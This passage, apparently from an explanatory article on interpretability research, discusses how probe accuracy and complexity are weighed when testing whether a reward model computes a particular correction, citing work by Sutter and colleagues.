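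Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and an earlier debate about how powerful probes should be did not produce one. Researchers can avoid choosing a weighting by reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, for both the reward model and the controls. In the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, while the most powerful map worked almost perfectly from the start. If a simple map is enough to find a correction for useful addresses in the reward model, but finding it in the controls takes a complicated one, the reward model is more likely to be making the correction itself.
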